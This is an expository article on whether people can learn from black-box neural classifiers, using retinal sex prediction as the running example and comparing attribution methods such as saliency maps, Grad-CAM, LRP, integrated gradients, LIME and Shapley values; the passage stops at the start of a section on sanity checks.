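# Learning from black-box neural classifiers: whether users can gain knowledge from them, and how to extract it

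## What a classifier has learned and what a user could learn from it

A classifier is a system that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of several classes. Most image classifiers today are neural networks. They learn from labelled examples instead of following rules written by people, and they may come to rely on signs that no person has noticed. Researchers in medicine, economics and computer science have therefore begun to ask whether a person can discover those signs by studying the network. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) use the phrase "learn from the learners" for this.

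The standard example is a network that tells a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists have examined retinas since the mid-1800s but had no way of telling a man's from a woman's by eye. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients. For sex, the networks reached an AUC of 0.97 in both groups. AUC (area under the curve) is here the chance that a randomly chosen man gets a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached 0.93 without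 writing any code, and their network gave the right sex for 86.5% of photographs. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of photographs, one from each sex, and asked them to pick the man's. Before any training, the ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, no better than chance.

### How a deep network classifies

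A network receives a photograph as a long list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The list passes through a sequence of layers, each made up of many small units called neurons. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, describe a neuron as taking the outputs of the previous layer, multiplying each by its own number (a weight), adding the products, and applying a simple non-linear function to the sum. One common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

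The network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The training program runs an image through the network, compares the answer with the correct label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this for every image in the collection, usually going through the whole collection many times. The network that Poplin and colleagues used has 22 million weights.

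We can divide such a network into two parts. The earlier layers, called the feature extractor, turn the raw input into a shorter list of numbers called features, and the last layer or layers, called the classifier head, turn the features into a class. *Intervening in Black Box* (2025) writes this as f(x) = h(g(x)), where x is the image, g the extractor and h the head. Engineers can replace the head and keep the extractor. Delavari and colleagues started from a network whose head sorted everyday pictures into 1,000 classes, and replaced the last layer with a new one that takes in 4,096 features and outputs two scores, male and female. They trained only the new layer for the first two passes through the data, then trained the whole network.

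Engineers call a neural network a black box because users can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow its computation, even if they can read every weight. This is partly because the network is large and its features have no names. *Fuzzy Logic Function as a Post-hoc Explanator of the Nonlinear Classifier* (Klimo and Králik, 2024) adds another reason, that non-linear systems lack superposition. In a linear system, the effect of two changes together is the sum of their separate effects, so a person can study the inputs one at a time and add up the results. A non-linear network does not have this property, even with only two inputs.

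Let the inputs a and b each be 0 or 1. One neuron computes p = max(0, a + b), another computes q = max(0, a + b − 1), and the output is p − 2q. The table compares this network with a linear system that computes 2a + 3b.

| a | b | Linear output, 2a + 3b | Network output, p − 2q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

In the linear system, switching b on adds 3 whatever the value of a. In the small network, switching b on raises the output by 1 when a is off and lowers it by 1 when a is on. Switching on either input alone adds 1, so the separate effects add up to 2, but switching on both leaves the output unchanged. The effect of b therefore can't be stated without specifying a, and a photograph has hundreds of thousands of such inputs.

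### Three things a user might gain

Learning from a network can mean different things. A user might learn to predict the network's output. A user might learn to do the task without the network or its explanations, and their score when they do so is their unaided accuracy. Or a user might learn a stated rule that is true of the world, such as "male retinas have more branching vessels".

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, base their definition of knowledge extraction on unaided performance. Their measure is E[φ(H⁺)], where H⁺ is the person after the teaching, φ is that person's score on a later task, and E is the average over people and systems. They add that the result can be interpreted only by comparing it with alternatives, including a group that got no explanation. Philosophers disagree over which of these gains count as knowledge, but in practice it matters more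 that a user can make any one of them without the others.

A user who learns to predict a network's outputs may still be poor at predicting the true class. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, imagine a collection of photographs in which every dog is outdoors and every cat is indoors. A network trained on it may sort by the background. A feature like this, which predicts the class in the training data but is irrelevant to the question of interest, is called a shortcut. A user who works out the shortcut can predict the network perfectly but will mistake a cat outdoors for a dog. Ludwig and Mullainathan's own experiment shows a milder version of this problem. Their algorithm predicts from a defendant's mug shot whether a judge will order jail before trial, and volunteers learned to tell, with nearly 70% accuracy, which of two altered faces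 it would score higher. But the algorithm's AUC for the judges' real decisions was only 0.625, so even someone who could copy its scores exactly would rank a jailed defendant above a released one in only 62.5% of pairs.

A person who is good at the task can't necessarily predict the network's answers either. Korot and colleagues found that their network identified the patient's sex correctly in only 69.4% of photographs in which disease affected the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. Someone who knew the sex of each of these patients would therefore have mispredicted the network's answer in about three cases out of ten. People can also gain skill without learning an explicit rule. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), four chess grandmasters looked at example positions with the moves of the chess program AlphaZero. They afterwards found more such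 moves themselves, though nobody had put the underlying idea into words for them.

A true rule can be nearly useless to the person who knows it. Delavari and colleagues counted the points where blood vessels meet or end in the eye and found an average of 349 in male eyes and 333 in female eyes, with a standard deviation of about 55 in each group. If the counts are normally distributed, someone who is shown one male and one female eye and picks the one with more of these points as male will be right about 58% of the time. The rule also may not describe the network, which may well sort eyes by something else. Vinuesa and colleagues defend simple rules even when they are less accurate. Galileo's rule that falling objects accelerate at a constant rate ignores air resistance and so is wrong about many real falls, but physicists could later add air resistance to it.

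The gains often come together. Delavari and colleagues describe an older study of sexing day-old chicks, a job thought to need years of practice. Novices soon did as well as professionals once the one distinguishing feature was explained to them, so the hard part of that task was finding the rule.

### When there is something to extract

Trying to learn from a network is worthwhile only if the network has learned something real. It has to beat chance on data kept out of its training, because a system with millions of weights can fit its training examples by accident. People run the same risk with far fewer variables. In an example from Ludwig and Mullainathan, every item has several yes-or-no traits, only one of which matters, and someone compares one positive item with one negative item. The two will differ on about half the traits, so with forty traits, about twenty explanations fit the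 evidence, and all but one are false.

The chance level depends on the data. Women made up 56% of Korot and colleagues' test set, so a program that always answered "woman" would have scored about 56%, compared with the network's 86.5%. Delavari and colleagues also trained a second network on the same photographs with the sex labels shuffled. Its AUC on their two test sets was 0.48 and 0.42, compared with 0.66 and 0.73 for the network trained on the original labels. Those last two figures are modest (the development set held 4,746 images, while Poplin and colleagues had well over a million), but a scoring fault that inflated one network's AUC should have inflated the other's too.

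New data from the same source may contain the same shortcut, in which case a good score proves little. Data from elsewhere are a harder test. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital, where many patients had diseased eyes, the accuracy of Korot's network dropped to 78.6%. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, trained and tested networks on a mixed clinical population and got an AUC of 0.80. In both cases, the signal was weaker but still present. Delavari and colleagues also excluded all diseased eyes before training, because if a disease were more common in one sex, the network could have used signs of that disease to predict sex.

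A network can beat chance using only what people already know, so beating chance is not enough to show a discovery. Ludwig and Mullainathan checked their algorithm against age, gender, race, skin colour and four impressions that psychologists had studied in faces: dominance, trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence. Together these explained 22.3% of the variation in the algorithm's predictions, and controlling for them hardly reduced its power to predict the judges' decisions. The comparison is looser for the retina. Korot and colleagues cite an earlier model that used hand-chosen measurements and reached an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.93 for their own. The earlier model was based on 111 photographs of people aged 26 on average, so part of the gap may come from the sample.

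People may also sense things they have never listed. To test for this, Ludwig and Mullainathan showed volunteers fifty pairs of defendants, matched on gender, race and age, and asked which of the two a judge had jailed. The volunteers received feedback and were paid for correct guesses. They did modestly well, but the algorithm did much better, and it kept most of its predictive power after the researchers accounted for the guesses. The ophthalmologists scored only 51.6%, so their guesses showed hardly any unlisted knowledge to account for.

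### What only machines know and what only people know

Schut and colleagues express the same idea with sets. M is machine knowledge and H is human knowledge, so M ∩ H is what the two share, M − H is found only in the machine, and H − M only in people. In their view, most research on explaining networks has dealt only with the shared part, translating what the machine does into terms people already have. The tests against known variables and against people's guesses are ways to show that M − H is not empty.

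The border depends on which people one has in mind. A medical student can learn a great deal from a network that has learned nothing new to a consultant, and Kenny and colleagues count that as knowledge extraction too. Some of M − H may also be permanently out of people's reach. Korot and colleagues ran their network on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade, and it was still right in 77.0% of them. They suspect it used brightness differences too slight for people to see. If so, a user could learn that the signal exists and perhaps where it lies, but not how to spot it. Ludwig and Mullainathan concede that their procedure cannot bring out a concept people do not yet understand, because it needs people to name what they see.

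People also know things that an algorithm does not, and simply comparing their accuracy will not reveal this. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, studied emergency physicians who decide whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, alongside a standard risk score with nine inputs. They paired patients whose inputs were nearly the same, randomly swapped the physicians' decisions within pairs, and repeated this many times. If the physicians used only the nine inputs, swapping should not affect how well the decisions fit the outcomes, but the real decisions fit better than the swapped ones. So the physicians had information that the score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, improve predictions by using expert judgment for cases that the algorithm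 cannot distinguish.

### Explanations and what they can get right

Researchers can make a classifier readable from the start, for instance by building it as a set of logical rules, or they can train a network and explain it afterwards without changing it. Klimo and Králik choose the second approach, called post-hoc explanation, because they do not want to sacrifice the black box's accuracy for readability.

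Post-hoc explanations come in several forms. An attribution scores how much each input or feature contributed to one decision; for an image, the scores form a heatmap over the pixels. A concept vector is a direction in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) that represents a recognisable property, such as having a beak. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that expecting concepts to lie along straight directions is a strong assumption, though it has worked surprisingly often. A surrogate is a simpler, readable model built to give the same decisions as the black box. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) mentions a widespread version that approximates the whole network with a single decision tree.

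The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same class as the black box, whether or not that class is right. Klimo and Králik trained a network to classify small pictures of clothing, and it was right 92.46% of the time. Their best surrogate, a logical function over the network's features, agreed with it on every test picture, so it also repeated all the network's mistakes, about 7.5 per hundred pictures. A simpler version agreed with the network on 91.83% of the pictures. Given only that figure and the network's accuracy, the simpler version's own accuracy could be anywhere from 84.3% to 99.4%, depending on how many of its disagreements were on pictures the network had classified correctly. Fidelity is therefore the right measure for a user who wants to predict the network, but a user who wants to do the task needs to know the surrogate's accuracy.

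A surrogate with perfect fidelity may still work differently from the network. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network computes, and Vinuesa and colleagues warn that explanations without it can give a false sense of understanding. Suppose every dog in a collection of pictures wears a collar and stands on grass, and no cat does either. If the network sorts by the grass and the surrogate by the collar, they will agree on every picture in the collection but disagree on a new picture of a dog wearing a collar on a sofa.

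## Attributing a decision to input features

There are many ways to score how much each input contributed to a decision, and the scores can disagree even when every calculation is correct. A function with two inputs is enough to show this:

f(a, b) = max(0, 2a + b − 1)

The example is a single neuron with weights 2 and 1, whose output f is zero unless 2a + b exceeds the threshold of 1. The input to explain is a = b = 1, where f = 2. Most methods also need a baseline, an input that represents the absence of signal. Here it is a = b = 0, where f = 0. If only a is 1, f = 1, and if only b is 1, f = 0. The question is how much of the output of 2 comes from a and how much from b.

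### The gradient and its variants

The simplest method asks how fast the output would change if one input changed slightly. This rate is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it for image classifiers as

w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at the image I₀,

where S is the network's score for one class and I is the image. They ignored the sign, kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, and called the result a saliency map. It takes one backward pass through the network, the same kind of computation that training uses to correct the weights. In the example, a = b = 1 lies above the threshold, where f behaves like 2a + b − 1, so the gradient is (2, 1).

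Montavon and colleagues point out that a gradient shows what would make a picture more or less of a car to the network, rather than what makes it a car. A common remedy is to multiply the gradient by the input, Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, so that a feature scores highly only if it is present and the output is sensitive to it. In the example, this gives 1 × 2 = 2 for a and 1 × 1 = 1 for b. The scores add up to 3, but the output is 2.

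Gradients also fail to measure a feature's contribution where the function has levelled off, a problem called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

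Two older methods alter the backward pass. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a DeconvNet to find which pattern in an image had excited a given neuron. DeconvNet sets all other activations in that neuron's layer to zero and runs the layers in reverse. Where the network had kept only the largest value in a small area, DeconvNet puts the value back in its original position. It then sets negative values to zero, applies flipped versions of the layer's filters, and repeats these steps until it reaches the pixels.

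Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is almost the same as computing a gradient. The two differ at neurons that turn negative sums into zero. Computing a gradient blocks the backward signal there if the neuron's sum was negative in the forward pass, while DeconvNet blocks the signal if the signal itself is negative. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which blocks the signal in either case. The table shows what each method passes on.

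| Neuron's sum on the way forward | Signal coming back | Gradient passes on | DeconvNet passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| +3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation therefore keeps only the paths along which every neuron was active and raised the score. Its images are sharper, but their values are harder to interpret because they aren't rates of change and don't add up to the output. In the example, the backward pass produces no negative values, so all three methods give (2, 1).

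### Grad-CAM

Another weakness of guided backpropagation is that its maps for "cat" and "dog" look nearly the same when a photograph contains both animals. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that separates the two. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters over the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each place.

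The user picks a class, with score y, and a layer, usually the last convolutional one. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of y with respect to every cell of each feature map Aᵏ and averages it over the map's Z cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

This average is the weight of filter k for the chosen class. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

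Suppose one filter responds with 3 in the top left corner of the image and has weight 2, and another responds with 2 in the bottom right corner and has weight −1. The weighted sums are 6 and −2. Grad-CAM sets negative sums to zero, so the heatmap shows 6 in the top left and 0 in the bottom right. It therefore marks the regions whose features raise the score of this class.

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but its map is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer had 14 × 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a 16 × 16 pixel square in a photograph 224 pixels wide. They recovered some detail by multiplying the map by the guided backpropagation map. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis, notes that Grad-CAM is also affected by saturation, since it takes its gradients at a single point. Score-CAM, a later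 variant, avoids gradients and weights each feature map by the network's class score from extra forward passes.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, started from the output score itself. Their method, LRP for short, hands the score back through the network layer by layer without losing any of it. If neuron k holds relevance Rₖ and passes the share Rⱼ←ₖ to neuron j in the layer below, the shares must satisfy

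Σⱼ Rⱼ←ₖ = Rₖ.

Each lower neuron then adds up what it receives. Because every layer conserves the total, the scores of the inputs add up to f(x). Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current entering at one end must come out at the others. LRP computes how much of the score goes back to each input in one forward and one backward pass.

Conservation alone does not determine the shares. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, describe two useless heatmaps that both conserve the score: one spreads it evenly over all pixels and the other puts all of it on the first pixel. LRP therefore needs a further rule. A common one divides relevance in proportion to each neuron's positive contribution:

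Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼw⁺ⱼₖ / Σⱼ aⱼw⁺ⱼₖ) Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j and w⁺ⱼₖ is its weight towards neuron k, counted as zero if negative. In the example, a contributes 2 and b contributes 1, so a gets two thirds of the output and b gets one third, which gives the attributions (4/3, 2/3).

Other rules give different scores. The ε-rule adds a constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applied it with ε = 1 to the last layer of a network that classifies tissue images. With that value, and with the threshold left out of the denominator, the example gives 2 × 2/4 = 1 for a and 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 for b. These scores add up to 1.5 instead of 2 because of the constant in the denominator.

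LRP scores also depend on the network's internal structure. Let one neuron compute u = max(0, 2a + 2b), another v = max(0, b), and the output neuron max(0, u − v − 1). For non-negative inputs, this network gives the same output as the original neuron. But v has a negative weight, so the proportional rule assigns all the relevance to u, which splits it evenly between a and b, and the scores become (1, 1). Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a flaw and require that two networks with identical outputs get identical attributions. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), LRP violates this requirement, while SHAP, described below, meets it. The flaw matters most to someone who wants to learn about the task, because two networks that always give the same outputs contain the same information about it. Someone studying the inside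 of one particular network may want the scores to reflect its structure.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which keeps the gradient but measures it in many places. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each input has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

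In the example, a and b both equal t along the line, so f = max(0, 3t − 1). For the first third of the line, f stays at zero and both gradients are zero. For the remaining two thirds, the gradients are 2 and 1. The averages are 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 for a and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 for b, which add up to 2. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Averaging the gradients also solves the saturation problem. In their function, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so x gets 2 × 1/2 = 1.

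A program approximates the integral with a sum over small steps. Between 20 and 300 gradient computations usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. Users can check the total against the value that completeness requires, and if it is far off, the steps are too large.

### Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

The remaining methods remove parts of the input and measure how the output changes. They don't need access to the network's internals, so they work on any classifier.

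Occlusion removes one part of the input at a time and scores that part as f(x) minus f(x without that part). In the example, removing a lowers the output from 2 to 0 and removing b lowers it from 2 to 1, so the scores are (2, 1), which again add up to 3. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the network's prediction became "tennis ball" because the dog had one with it. Each position of the square requires one run of the network.

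LIME removes many parts at once and fits a simple formula to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the image into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. They grey out random selections of these patches, run the network on each altered image, and look for a linear formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g).

The sum runs over the altered images z. The weight π(z) is larger for images that resemble the original, and Ω(g) penalises long formulas. The scores are the coefficients of g, the simple formula that best imitates the network near this image. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues took about ten minutes per image to explain a large network's predictions.

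LIME's scores depend on how it weights the combinations of a and b. If all four count equally, the best-fitting formula for the example is 1.5a + 0.5b − 0.25, which gives 1.75 at a = b = 1, slightly below the output. If the combination furthest from the input, with both switched off, has almost no weight, the formula approaches 2a + b − 1, and the scores approach those of occlusion.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. The method adds the inputs one by one to the baseline, notes how much each raises the output when it joins, and averages over all orders. If a joins first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and b then raises it from 1 to 2. If b joins first, it adds nothing, and a then adds 2. The averages are (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 for a and (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for b, which add up to 2. For n inputs the formula is

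φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)],

where S runs over all sets of inputs that leave out i, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

An exact calculation needs the output for all 2ⁿ sets of features. Ten patches make 1,024 sets, but for a photograph of 100 × 100 pixels, even adding the pixels in a single order takes 10,000 runs. Lundberg and Lee (2017) made estimates practical with SHAP, a family of methods introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. One of these, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with weights chosen so that the best-fitting coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, which a program can then estimate from a sample of sets. Kernel SHAP still takes a lot of computation. Vinuesa and colleagues recommend a gradient-based version that can handle hundreds of millions of points, for instance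 in simulations of turbulent flow.

### Why correct calculations disagree

The table lists each method, the question it is used to answer, and what it requires to run. Grad-CAM has no entry for the example because a single neuron has no feature maps.

| Method | Question | Cost for one image | Scores (a, b) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (saliency map) | Which small changes would move the score most? | One backward pass | (2, 1) | 3 |
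| Gradient × input | Which features are present and also move the score? | One backward pass | (2, 1) | 3 |
| DeconvNet | Which pattern excited this neuron? | One backward pass | (2, 1) | 3 |
| Guided backpropagation | Which pattern excited it through active, positive routes only? | One backward pass | (2, 1) | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | Which regions hold features that raise this class's score? | Part of a backward pass | – | – |
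| LRP, proportional rule | How much of the score goes back to each input? | One backward pass | (4/3, 2/3) | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | What does each input add if all rise together from the baseline? | 20 to 300 backward passes | (4/3, 2/3) | 2 |
| Occlusion | How far does the score fall if only this part is missing? | One run per part | (2, 1) | 3 |
| LIME | Which simple formula imitates the network near this image? | Often thousands of runs | (1.5, 0.5) to (2, 1) | 2 to 3 |
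| Shapley values | What does each input add on average, over all orders of joining? | 2ⁿ runs, or a sample | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 |

All the disagreements in the example come from the threshold. Without it the function would be 2a + b, and every method in the table that gives scores would give (2, 1). The threshold reduces the total from 3 to 2, and the methods divide this reduction differently between the inputs. The gradient methods and occlusion subtract it from neither score, so their scores still add up to 3. Integrated gradients and LRP subtract it in proportion to the weights, two thirds from a and one third from b. Shapley values subtract half from each. The function does not determine which division is right.

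We can also see the difference as a choice of route from the baseline to the input. Integrated gradients follows the straight line, raising a and b together. Shapley values average each input's effect over the two routes that switch on one input at a time. Occlusion uses only the last step of each of those routes, and gradient × input uses only the slope at the input.

The gap can be wider than in this example. Sundararajan and colleagues, who developed integrated gradients, take f = min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight path from the baseline. Shapley values assign 1/2 to each input, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

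Mathematical proofs do not settle which method to use either. Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores add up to the output, missing features score zero, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every combination of the others. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that follow a single path from a baseline input to the actual one, only integrated gradients always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. Both proofs are correct because Lundberg and Lee treat features as either present or absent, while Sundararajan and colleagues also use the values in between. A user therefore has to decide which question to ask before choosing a method.

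### Choices that change the heatmap

The baseline matters as much as the method. In the example, a = 0, b = 1 is also a possible baseline, since f is zero there too. Only a then differs between baseline and input, so integrated gradients and Shapley values both give (2, 0), and b no longer gets any credit. SHAP usually replaces missing features with values drawn from the data. If a and b are independently 0 or 1 with equal chance, the average output is 0.75, and the Shapley values become 0.875 and 0.375. They add up to 1.25, the difference between the output for this input and the average output.

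For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline, provided the network gives it a score near zero. Under their formula, a pixel that is black in the photograph gets an attribution score of zero even if the network relies on it, because it is the same as the baseline. Montavon, Bach and colleagues instead illustrate a baseline for "building" with a copy of the photograph in which the building is blurred. A similar baseline is harder to make for a network that predicts sex from a retina, because it is difficult even to picture a retina without signs of either sex.

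Occlusion and LIME also have a baseline, which is whatever replaces the hidden part of the input. A grey patch may lower the score because it hides something important, or because the network's training data had no images with grey patches.

Grad-CAM and LRP can explain both hidden layers and the output. The last convolutional layer is the usual compromise for Grad-CAM because its filters respond to meaningful parts of objects and the layer still preserves their positions. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers separated the classes much less well.

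The user also chooses which class the heatmap is for, and can pick one that the network did not predict. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked a network that answers questions about pictures what colour a fire hydrant was, the map for "red" covered the hydrant's lower part and the map for "yellow" covered its cap. In another test, they altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. Grad-CAM still located the dog and the cat when they requested maps for those classes. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a convincing map for a class is not evidence that the network predicted that class.

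The explanation also depends on which number represents the class. Most classifiers turn their raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so the probability of "dog" can rise only because the score for "cat" has fallen. Simonyan et al. and Selvaraju et al. both use the raw score to keep other classes out of the explanation.

Finally, the user chooses whether to score pixels or regions. Regions take less computation and are easier to read, but they limit what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No selection of regions can explain its decisions, because the tone covers the whole image. With methods that divide the output among the input features, a user can score pixels and later add up the scores over any region. Montavon and colleagues describe a study that added up scores over the object and over its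 surroundings to measure how much a network relied on context. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation do not allow such sums.

### Where the network looks and what it sees there

A heatmap shows which places in an image affect the network's score, in the sense defined by the chosen method. People often say that it shows where the network is looking, but this is a figure of speech, and Vinuesa and colleagues warn that words such as "attending" can hide what a network computes.

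Attributing a decision to input features can help users find and correct a bias in the training data. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on photographs from an image search, and it was right on only 82% of the test photographs. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was sorting by gender. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of photographs the same, and retrained the network, which then reached 90% on a more balanced test set.

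But the heatmaps showed only that the face mattered. The researchers supplied the idea of gender themselves, because they knew what faces and hair reveal. Similarly, when Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, the scores were concentrated on a few small spots, positive around the edges and negative inside. These spots looked like lesions people could already recognise.

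When nobody knows which sign a network uses, a heatmap can narrow the search to one area but does not identify the sign. Suppose a network predicts a person's sex from a retinal image, and the heatmap highlights the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The network might respond to the disc's size, its colour, the sharpness of its edge or the angle of the vessels that cross it, and all of these would produce the same bright spot. Even with familiar objects, Selvaraju and colleagues note that Grad-CAM easily finds the cat in a photograph but leaves it unclear why the network predicts "tiger cat" and not another kind of cat.

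Attributions are easier to interpret when the inputs already have a meaning, as words do, because a highlighted word shows what the evidence is as well as where it is, while a highlighted pixel shows only where. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted internet posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. It relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, nearly all of them about atheism. The word came from the posts' headers, so anyone could see from the explanation that the classifier was using a shortcut. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. They found a reusable rule, that "total number" signals a numerical answer, and a false one, that "charles" signals a yes or no answer.

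Heatmaps also do not show how features interact. The small network in the previous section, p − 2q, outputs 1 if exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. With both inputs on and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and Shapley values give each input a score of 0. A network whose output did not depend on either input would get the same scores, but switching off either input changes this network's output. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients does not address such interactions.

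A heatmap also explains only one decision, so a user who wants a general rule has to compare many of them. Ribeiro and colleagues offer a procedure for picking a small, varied set of cases to compare. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) extends LRP to follow only the relevance that passes through one chosen filter. This gives the user a separate heatmap for each filter, but the user still has to work out what the filter responds to.

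### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

All of these methods date from before 2018, except for later variants such as Score-CAM, and several are still standard. Grad-CAM and its relatives dominate work on images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a review from October 2026, covers 32 studies, of which 21 use Grad-CAM or a relative, five use LRP, four use integrated gradients or plain saliency maps, and two use SHAP. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, published in September 2026, Grad-CAM accounts for 36 of 76 uses of an explanation method.

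SHAP is the most used method where the inputs are measurements or words. *Explainable AI in healthcare*, an April 2026 review of 36 studies, most of them outside imaging, found about 21 that used SHAP, 12 that used Grad-CAM and 11 that used LIME. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts on language processing. Eight had used SHAP, seven LIME and six a gradient method such as integrated gradients.

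DeconvNet and guided backpropagation are not among the leading methods in any of these counts, but they still appear in more specialised work. For example, Klimo and Králik applied both, along with saliency maps and LRP, to a network's hidden features instead of its pixels, to provide inputs for their logical rules.

Many researchers who build medical classifiers use no explanation method. Only 40 of the 213 studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* and 47 of the 127 in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* include one. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a June 2026 study with heart specialists, attributes the frequent use of the explanation methods SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM in healthcare to their popularity rather than to any systematic comparison.

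## Testing whether an attribution describes the classifier

A heatmap can look convincing even if it depends little on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) with an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The filter needs no training and doesn't use a classifier, but its output closely resembles the maps that some attribution methods produce. Someone judging by eye could therefore mistake an outline of the photograph for an explanation of the network's decision.

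An attribution map can be checked against either of two sets of features: those that determine the label in the data, or those that influence the network's output. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the two. Faithfulness concerns only the network, so a map is still faithful if it correctly shows the network relying on a feature that is useless for determining the label.

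### Scrambling the network

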